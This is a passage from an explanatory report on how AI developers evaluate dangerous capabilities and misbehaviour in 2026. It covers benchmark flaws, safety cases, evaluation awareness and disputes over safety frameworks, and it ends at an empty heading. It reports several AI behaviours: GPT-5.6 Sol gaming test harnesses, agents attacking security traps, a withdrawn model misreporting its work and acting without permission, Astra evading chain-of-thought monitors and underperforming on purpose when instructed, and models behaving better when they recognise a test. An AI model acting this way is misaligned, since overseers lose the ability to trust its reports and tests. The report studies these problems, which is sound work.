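where the developer estimates *C* and *k* from the ten worst queries in its sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the recipe, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen from six to four, or by a third. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 has a chance of about one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. A developer that had asked 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

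To check the method, the researchers generated large sets of queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small samples of them, and compared the forecasts with results from the remaining queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. In a broader set of comparisons, which included samples as small as 100 queries, forecasts of the risk from the single worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

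An error of a factor of ten is large when estimating how many people will be hurt, but the estimate is often good enough to tell whether a behaviour will occur at all. Like any sampling method, this one assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. In the misuse experiments it also assumes that attackers don't adapt, though real attackers reword a request after a refusal. Still, for behaviour of this kind, a developer would now find it harder to argue that a danger was unknowable merely because it never appeared in 1,000 runs.

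An engineer trying to fix a problem would rather have examples of it than a numerical forecast. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of producing realistic transcripts in which a model misbehaves, and counts how many runs each method needs. None of the earlier training methods beat the basic approach of running the model until enough bad transcripts accumulate and then training a copy of the model on them. If a behaviour occurs once in a million runs, this approach needs about a million runs to collect each example. Some of the benchmark's behaviours are also simple patterns in text, such as swearing or switching language, which are much easier to recognise than an agent acting without permission.

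### The trial with laboratory novices

In biology, the least certain step in inferring risk from a model's test results is usually whether a person could carry out the laboratory work. Models already outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, but these tests leave out manual skill and don't show whether a beginner knows what to ask or can follow the answer through weeks of work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) therefore reports a preregistered, randomised trial with 153 novices, some of whom had help from AI models while the rest had only the internet. Independent judges assessed the work, and the paper describes the trial as the largest public one of its kind.

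Of the 77 novices with AI help, 4 (5.2%) completed the main series of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). These counts are too small to be good evidence that the models didn't help, or slightly hindered, the novices. Two more completions in the AI group would have given it the higher completion rate.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. A rough 95% interval calculated from those counts puts the AI group's chance of finishing between about a fifth and nearly three times the other group's. If AI help had doubled the chance of finishing, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. The trial failed to show that AI helped novices finish, which is much weaker than showing that it didn't help.

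The researchers also analysed individual tasks, where many more people succeeded. A pooled analysis estimated that AI help made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests uplift, but the interval also allows for AI making success less likely. The estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers had not planned this post hoc analysis before they had the data. However, small effects on single tasks can compound. If someone needed to succeed at three tasks in a row, and AI independently made success in each 1.4 times as likely, her chance of completing all three would be 2.7 times as high. At the ends of the interval, it would be 0.4 times or 18 times as high.

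The trial is also out of date. It tested models from the middle of 2025, which were more than half a year old when the results appeared and are now well over a year old. If those models had helped novices a great deal, one could reasonably assume that later, more capable models help at least as much. But the trial showed no clear help, and later models might still provide it. The results also came too late to inform decisions about releasing the tested models. A developer releasing a model in December 2026 needs evidence about that model, and a trial that takes months will often finish after the model is released.

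### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Companies therefore have to decide while the evidence is still coming in. OpenAI's safety framework has two main levels for cyber ability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

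On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. Staff had come to that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of preliminary tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

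By 1 September the company had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can produce working attacks on known flaws. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public only that summer, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better on these than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

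This result rules in a great deal. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the assessments OpenAI describes concern one browser and one operating system. OpenAI must have inferred that a model able to defeat these could defeat others, which is surely sensible, because such software is among the best defended in the world. Even ruling in a capability usually requires some extrapolation from the tasks in a test to the general wording of a threshold.

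OpenAI classified Astra as Critical based on what the model can do, but argued that its safeguards made the remaining risk of releasing it acceptable. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also set traps, based on the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model would attack the security systems around it instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

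The drop from 56% to zero is far too large to be due to chance in any reasonably sized test. It is much weaker evidence of how close Astra's true rate is to zero. If the model never misbehaved in 100 tests, its true rate could still be 3%. That is one reason to keep a monitor running on a model that has never misbehaved in a trap, as OpenAI did.

### Two other decisions

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not the higher one for novel weapons. These two findings need different kinds of support. An expert can compare the model's advice about a known weapon with a method that works. There is no correct answer to compare with advice about a novel weapon, and no responsible person will make the weapon to test it. The negative finding therefore depends more on expert judgment, a problem Anthropic had already complained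 about when it ruled out a threshold for Claude Opus 4.6.

Later in September, OpenAI withheld a model because of how it behaved. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

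This inference was easier than most because OpenAI was comparing two models. A test that exaggerates deception will probably do so for both models, so the comparison can be sound even when neither figure is right. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so customers lost little by keeping it, which made the decision easier too. Sam Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business.

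The finding will still matter because OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later GPT-6 models. If one of those models misleads a customer about what it has done, OpenAI will already have actual knowledge that an earlier model with the same base did the same in tests. OpenAI could respond that further training removed the problem, but it would need test results to support that.

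### Is a cautious classification an admission?

Suppose criminals use Astra to shut down a hospital's network and a patient dies. Her family's lawyer points to OpenAI's announcement of 7 August. Did OpenAI admit in that announcement that the harm was foreseeable?

There is a good argument that the attack on the hospital was foreseeable, since harm can be foreseeable without being likely. OpenAI had defined the dangerous ability years in advance, tested for it, told the public that Astra might have it, and stopped some of its own work for that reason. The announcement also records when staff reached their conclusion, which plaintiffs normally have to establish from emails and testimony. OpenAI tracks cyber ability because it could lead to what its framework calls severe harm, so the company would struggle to claim that it had never considered an attack on a single hospital.

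OpenAI could reply that "cannot rule out" only means the evidence was inconclusive. A precautionary rule deliberately sets a low bar. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, published well before Astra, the company said it was planning "as though each new model" could reach the High level. Treating every model as potentially dangerous is poor evidence that a company expected harm from a particular one. A jury that knows about the death will probably read more into the announcement than anyone did in August, much as the mock jurors did with the drawbridge memorandum. It also seems unfair and unwise to penalise the company for saying openly what a rival with the same results might have kept to itself.

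Both sides are partly right, because they are arguing about different elements of negligence. The announcement is strong evidence that OpenAI could foresee serious cyberattacks with Astra's help, which is roughly as specific as foreseeability must be for a court to find a duty of care. It does little to show that OpenAI was careless. To decide that, the jury would consider what the company did once it knew, and the pauses, the monitoring and the limits on access would all count in its favour. A cautious label would hurt a developer most if the developer changed nothing after applying it.

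After 1 September, OpenAI could no longer call the evidence inconclusive, at least about Astra's ability. Even if OpenAI had said nothing in August, its staff would still have had the same test results, and a court could have ordered the company to produce them.

### Safety cases

All of these decisions involve reasoning beyond the score itself. Other industries record such reasoning in a safety case, a document in which the developer argues step by step that its system is safe enough for a particular use and gives evidence for each step. Safety cases became common in industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics said companies were following design rules without asking whether the result was safe. As Buhl and colleagues explain, a safety case has four parts: the objective the system must meet, the argument that it does, the evidence,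 and the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it can be trusted despite having the ability, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer can no longer argue that it is unable. For Astra, OpenAI had to rely instead on arguments about control, such as its monitors, and about trustworthiness, such as the clean record in the traps. This left OpenAI in a weaker position, because it is easier to support with tests the claim that a model can't cause a catastrophe than the claim that it won't.

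In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the illustrative limit is a yearly chance below one in 10 million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the same arithmetic as before, a developer would need about 30 million years without such an event to establish this from a clean record alone. The developer must instead support the claim by dividing it into smaller ones that people can test, but doubts about those smaller claims compound. If an argument depends on five independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the developer should be only 77% sure of the conclusion.

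Critics of safety cases in other industries say such cases create false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and find little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. A developer may also decide to release a model and only then assemble the argument for its safety. But even a biased argument has to state its assumptions, and an outsider can challenge an assumption such as "our test environments resemble customers' networks" much more easily than an unexplained rating of "low".

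In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because new abilities emerge as models improve. A model can do damage during training, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face during testing, so an argument written for the release date would come too late to prevent it.

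Under the guidelines, developers should measure alignment throughout training, contain the model and monitor what it does. They should also track whether the model recognises tests and set a level of recognition that would block further work. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that they should keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. In the earlier example of the agent that misused logins, this would at least guarantee that the logs existed, though somebody would still have to read them. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of a model inside the company or by customers.

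They also call for written dissents before a run, explaining how it could go wrong, and for a statement of the risks that remain. Mowshowitz thought the list would be a big improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full, but that it still wouldn't be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wanted an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That seems right as a matter of evidence, because a blocked attempt shows what the model tends to do as clearly as a successful one, and a developer with a small sample needs that data.

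By 18 November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before release. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI urged other companies to accept a similar burden of proof. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with evidence that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

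Who reviews the argument matters at least as much as its format. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's guidelines require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI also has an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board for decisions between stages. Buhl and colleagues say that an independent reviewer, such as an outside auditor, typically examines a safety case before the board or a regulator relies on it.

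## Why evaluation results can be wrong

A reviewer of a safety case has to check its test results as well as its reasoning. Even with thousands of runs and strong elicitation, a result can be wrong because the questions are faulty, the scoring is debatable, the harness (the software around the model) limits the model's performance, or the model has detected that it is being tested. Depending on the error, the model can look safer or more dangerous than it is.

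### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems that companies have widely used to measure progress. For each problem, a model gets a report of a real fault in open-source software and the code as it was before the fix. The model writes a repair, which counts only if it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

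In February 2026, OpenAI re-examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws, most of them tests that rejected correct repairs. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem did not mention that name.

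That makes about 82 flawed problems out of 500. The best models were scoring 80.9% at the time. A model with that score solved 97% of the other problems if it failed all 82 flawed ones, but only 77% if it somehow passed them all. In the first case, the model was nearly perfect on the other problems despite its lower overall score.

A model could pass a flawed problem because it had already seen the answer. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to the later software version that introduced that setting. OpenAI then used another model to test what GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google remembered. All the models tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem details word for word.

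Bad tests made scores on this benchmark too low, and leaked answers made them too high. Scores that are too low are worse for a developer trying to rule out a dangerous ability, because they make a capable model look safe.

OpenAI advised everyone to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a June 2026 correction to a set of very hard mathematics problems.

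| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems | About 82 flawed |
| SWE-bench Pro | All 731 public tasks with an automatic filter, then 286 of them closely | 200 broken, by AI agents with a researcher's final judgment; 249 broken, by engineers |
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 problems | 135 corrected and 12 removed (42% in all) |

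The best model on SWE-bench Pro must have passed at least 75 broken tasks. About 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, or 219, are broken, but the model scored 80.3% and so failed only 144. Some of the broken tasks it passed probably had tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair, a fault that the engineers found in about 9% of the benchmark. It may have passed others by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

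FrontierMath's errors mostly made models look weaker. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news digest that reproduces Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose for all models after the correction, while rankings stayed broadly similar. Errors like these have little effect on comparisons between models, but they can mislead a company whose safety framework has a fixed threshold, because a score that is too low can place a model below the threshold when it should be above it.

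These benchmarks test coding and mathematics, but OpenAI uses coding progress in its safety framework and warns that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases. Developers can reduce the errors by having specialists write new questions, keeping them private and having several people check each one. Keeping questions private prevents leaks but also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Checkers can also miss errors, as they did in SWE-bench Verified, where three engineers had approved every problem. Models can now do much of the checking, which is making it cheaper. In May, before people had finished their own review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems.

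### How to count a cheat

A sound test question can still produce a doubtful score if nobody has settled what counts as success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had this problem in June when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a model's ability as a "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to complete tasks that the model completes half the time.

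GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its standard harness. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another it extracted the source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
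| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Part of the problem is a shortage of long tasks. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder notes, so a few disputed attempts can change the result substantially.

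None of these rules is obviously right. A model that cheats might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with software skills it never showed. But finding the hidden tests is also a skill, and it may be more relevant to someone worried about break-ins. A developer could avoid some of these problems by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again. METR also thinks the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a clearer prohibition might help.

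METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That is a reasonable way to handle a broken measurement, but the conclusion then depends on the quality of the other evidence, and the trend is not a reliable guide to a model that departs from it.

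Refusals are hard to count, and the counting method can change an evaluation's result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave harmful requests to 35 models and tested whether varying the wording around each request changed how often they refused. The change was significant in 1 of 140 comparisons when a program searched the answers for keywords, and in 21 when an AI judge read them. Developers can check either method by having people mark a sample of the same answers.

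### The same model under a different harness

The harness includes the model's tools, instructions, limits and required answer format. On FrontierMath, for example, a model scores zero on a problem if it uses more than a million tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes), and each piece of code it runs must finish within 30 seconds. Evaluations need such limits, but someone misusing the model doesn't have to follow them.

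Changing only a test's answer format can hide a difference between two models. The Virology Capabilities Test, by the nonprofit SecureBio, has models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares two versions of the test. OpenAI had the model pick the one correct answer, while SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer.

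| Model | One correct answer | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |

The newer model did no better than the old one on the easier version, probably because both had reached the highest level of performance that version could measure. The newer model was clearly ahead on the harder version, though the set of questions also changed slightly, so the format may not explain the whole difference. A company that used the easier version and assessed only the increase in risk would have found none, even though someone deciding whether to release a new model needs to detect such an increase.

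The simplest remedy is to run a test in more than one way and publish all the results. Outsiders can also check their own set-up against a published score. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety says in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 before testing other models. Matching results rule out a mistake in one team's set-up, but they can't reveal a limit that both set-ups share.

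### Models that recognise a test

Each of these errors would occur even if the model did not detect that it was being tested. Evaluation awareness is a different problem, in which a model that detects a test may behave better during it than it does with customers.

Suppose an agent misuses a login in 0.6% of jobs, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, the developer will measure

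$$\text{measured rate} = (1-r) \times 0.6\%.$$

When *r* is 20%, the measured rate is 0.48%, which is close enough for most purposes. When *r* is 95%, the measured rate is 0.03%, and the developer has an 86% chance of seeing no misuse in 500 runs. A developer that knew *r* could correct for it, at least roughly, but *r* is difficult to determine.

Developers usually look for remarks by a model that it may be in a test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported on such remarks in their documents about recent models. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case from a 2026 Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being in a test.

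Counting such remarks gives at best a minimum for how often models recognize a test. Heidari and colleagues studied six models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They built a probe, a simple measurement of the numbers inside a model, from 16 pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether the model was dealing with a real user or an evaluator. The best probe for each model correctly distinguished a real conversation from a test question in more than 70% of pairs (guessing would give 50%). Yet the models rarely mentioned being tested. Another AI judged 3,000 answers from each model and found no sign of such awareness in at least 93.9% of them, and for one model it found a sign in only about 5 answers.

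The probe also barely predicted which answers would contain a remark. A developer therefore can't assume that the model suspected nothing in runs where it made no remark. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* makes the same point about monitoring, that people who read only what a model writes will miss awareness it doesn't write down.

What the probes detect is less clear. Nayan and colleagues had 37 models classify transcripts as tests or real use. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing. People scored 0.819. But when the researchers mixed the formats, so that some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked like casual chat, the best score fell to 0.622 and several models dropped to about 0.5. Those models had apparently learned to recognize the format of exam questions. That is much less alarming than recognizing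 that a developer is watching, but it can still distort results if customers' requests don't look like exams.

### Does awareness change what models do?

The evidence is mixed on whether awareness of evaluations changes how models behave. Heidari and colleagues cite one 2026 paper titled *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* and another titled *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*.

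Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. With no added note, the models complied 18.0% of the time on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% with a note that a grader would assess the answer, as one would expect if models behave better under observation. But it fell further, to 12.2%, with a note that the situation was real, which doesn't fit the idea that models are safe in tests and dangerous in use. Perhaps the models took both notes as a sign that the answer mattered.

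Describing the situation as hypothetical had little effect on compliance on average, though it raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one mid-sized model. In a separate experiment on a single model, outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the task was described as hypothetical. Most of the shift was to ambiguous answers, and compliance barely changed. Nayan and colleagues describe test results as an optimistic picture of how models behave in use, but their figures support the weaker claim that wording affects behaviour, in a direction that varies by model.

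Results can also depend on what kind of test the model takes the evaluation to be. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examines the written reasoning of one model, Qwen3-32B, as it answered dangerous requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. Awareness of being tested could therefore make the same model look more dangerous in one evaluation and safer in another.

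Researchers use "steering" to test whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. They alter the numbers inside the model so that it treats a test more like real use, or the reverse. Steering made one model, which researchers had trained to behave differently in tests, behave more as it did in real use, even when the prompt still contained a sign of a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) raises a serious objection to drawing strong conclusions from such experiments, because the change that reduces awareness may also affect the part of the model that controls refusals. If the model then complies more often, researchers can't tell whether it stopped suspecting a test or whether they weakened its refusals directly.

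Better tests would reduce the problem at its source. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that, in scenarios where an agent has an opportunity to misbehave, a plausible task matters more than realistic detail. A developer would do well to start with tasks that customers actually give their agents, and refine details such as names and email addresses later.

### Reading the model's reasoning

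Developers have relied on a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, to find out whether it noticed a test or planned something it shouldn't. This works only if the model writes down what drives its behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less dependable for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes could, even when it deliberately underperformed on a test. The model's system card calls the drop in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

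These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, and they don't show that it does this unprompted. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. It also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

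The second group of findings depends on how well OpenAI can detect misbehaviour. If the flags came from monitors that read the reasoning, and those monitors caught half the share of problems they did before, the number of flags would halve even if the model had not improved. OpenAI has other evidence, such as the clean record in the traps, so weaker detection is probably not the whole explanation. But a monitor's results are harder to interpret when its detection rate is less certain.

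METR had made a related argument in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches such cheating might also catch worse behaviour. If later models showed much less bad behaviour, METR wrote, it could become more worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Developers therefore seem to face suspicion whether or not their models misbehave in tests. METR argues that outsiders need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether a model has improved or is just hiding its bad behaviour better, and that ordinary tests before release can't settle this.

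Developers can at least avoid making the problem worse. METR praised OpenAI for not training models against their written reasoning, since a model penalized for writing out a bad plan may just stop writing it out. A model's design can also affect how readable its reasoning is. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's new design, mainly because other companies might take it further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

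### Standards for reporting tests

An outsider can't judge most of these errors without knowing how the developer ran the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard, developed in consultation with 23 experts, for reporting benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. Version 1 has 28 criteria. For example, a developer should give a sample question, explain how it scored the answers and checked their quality, describe how it elicited the model's capabilities, report results under alternative conditions, and state what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, an independent body can see it and confirm that it exists.

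Reed and colleagues, who all helped write the standard, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were published in spring 2025, before the standard, and were among the most detailed then available. All three fell short of the same seven criteria, including those that call for sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have refuted the conclusion. For instance, Anthropic reported a score on 33 private questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested factual recall or planning.

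A missing comparison can hide a danger that is otherwise in plain view. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others. (On the virology test, the people had taken the harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

STREAM assesses the quality of the report, not the test, so a developer could get full marks for describing a bad test perfectly. Its checklist also has no separate item on whether the model recognised that it was being tested, which now looks like a gap. Still, a reader who knows the answer format and the scoring rule can find many of the faults described here, which is hard to do from a percentage alone.

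### When an unreliable test is a warning

Suppose the water company's agent had passed all 500 tests before it used the engineer's login. The developer says it had no warning. A critic replies that the developer knew its tests were unreliable and should have looked further. Lawyers say a person is "on inquiry" when she knows enough that a reasonable person would investigate, and a court may then treat her as knowing what she would have found.

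The critic's reply is strong when the developer knew of a particular fault that would make its model look safer and could have corrected it at a reasonable cost. The reply is weak when it relies only on the general point that tests can be wrong. Everyone in the field knows that, and if it were enough, no developer could ever rely on a test. Knowing that a test is unreliable is also different from knowing of a danger.

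Which side is right often depends on timing. Before February 2026, a developer that relied on SWE-bench Verified could point to the engineers who had approved each problem. After OpenAI published its audit, a developer that treated a score near 81% as proof of its model's limits would have had a poor excuse. The audit required at least 828 reviews, six for each of 138 problems. If each review cost $200, a hypothetical price, the total would be about $166,000, which is little for a company training frontier models. Similarly, SecureBio published its recommended virology format only after OpenAI's report on o3, so OpenAI's choice of the easier format is much more excusable than the same choice would be today.

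A developer with several conflicting results is in a weaker position than one with a single wrong result. If it had METR's three estimates and cited only the 11.3 hours, it couldn't claim that the test gave no warning, because another estimate from the same data was over 270 hours. It would need a good reason for preferring the lowest figure, or other evidence, as METR had.

The strength of the critic's argument about evaluation awareness depends largely on what was in the logs. Suppose the agent wrote in 150 of the 500 runs that it was probably in a test, and the developer counted all 150 as clean. The critic then has the better argument, because the developer's own records contained the warning. Leaving those runs out would have raised the upper bound on the misuse rate only from 0.6% to about 0.9%, but the agent's remarks should also have made the developer doubt the other 350 runs.

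If the agent wrote nothing to suggest that it recognised the tests, and no available method could have revealed that it did, the developer has the better argument about the tests. But the developer may still have been careless if it knew the tests couldn't exclude a danger and didn't guard against it. For example, it could have made the agent ask a person before using any new login, which works whether or not the agent can recognise a test.

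## How disputes over safety findings arise and who settles them

A developer and its critics can read the same test results and still disagree about what should follow from them. In the public disputes of 2026, they mostly disagreed about what a rule required, which version of a model a result described, or whether the evidence was strong enough to justify intervention. More testing would have helped with only some of these disputes.

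### What a rule requires: GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cyber ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model had passed all three of the company's warning tests, so OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the High level. Within a week the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) explains that this was also an accusation of lawbreaking, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

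The dispute was over safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had several layers of protection against criminals misusing the model. Its safeguard against misalignment was a monitor that reviewed employees' coding sessions afterward, and OpenAI conceded in the system card that this could not prevent harm to the standard it would want for internal use.

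OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had only recently noticed. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, came to the same conclusion, according to Gallagher's account of the affair for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

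OpenAI's reading makes practical sense, because a model that can hack but can't stay on task for long poses little danger to the company running it. But courts often resolve a real ambiguity in a contract against whoever wrote it, and OpenAI wrote its own safety framework. A safety framework isn't a contract, so a court might not apply that rule, but a framework does little to constrain a company that can choose between two readings of it after releasing a model.

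Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company told Nolan that it hadn't shown any, judging by substitute tests and the opinions of internal experts. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust test of this ability. The evidence in its system card points both ways:

- The model completed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI took this to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy".
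- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis.
- Irregular, a security company, found that it often gave up or asked for hints against instructions. It solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of planning and carrying out attacks in several stages.

OpenAI also treated doubt differently in the two cases. It was unsure whether the model had either ability, but it assumed the model had cyber ability and lacked long-range autonomy. If it had asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy, it would have had trouble saying yes without a robust test. This seems a better criticism than the one about wording, because it holds whichever reading of the framework is right.

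California has not publicly decided the question. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme (Hu, Dastin and Cherney, 2026, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*). His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it in November, but over later cyber incidents. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) describes claims of public nuisance and deceptive promises about safety, with no mention of GPT-5.3-Codex.

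### Which version counts: Astra without its filters

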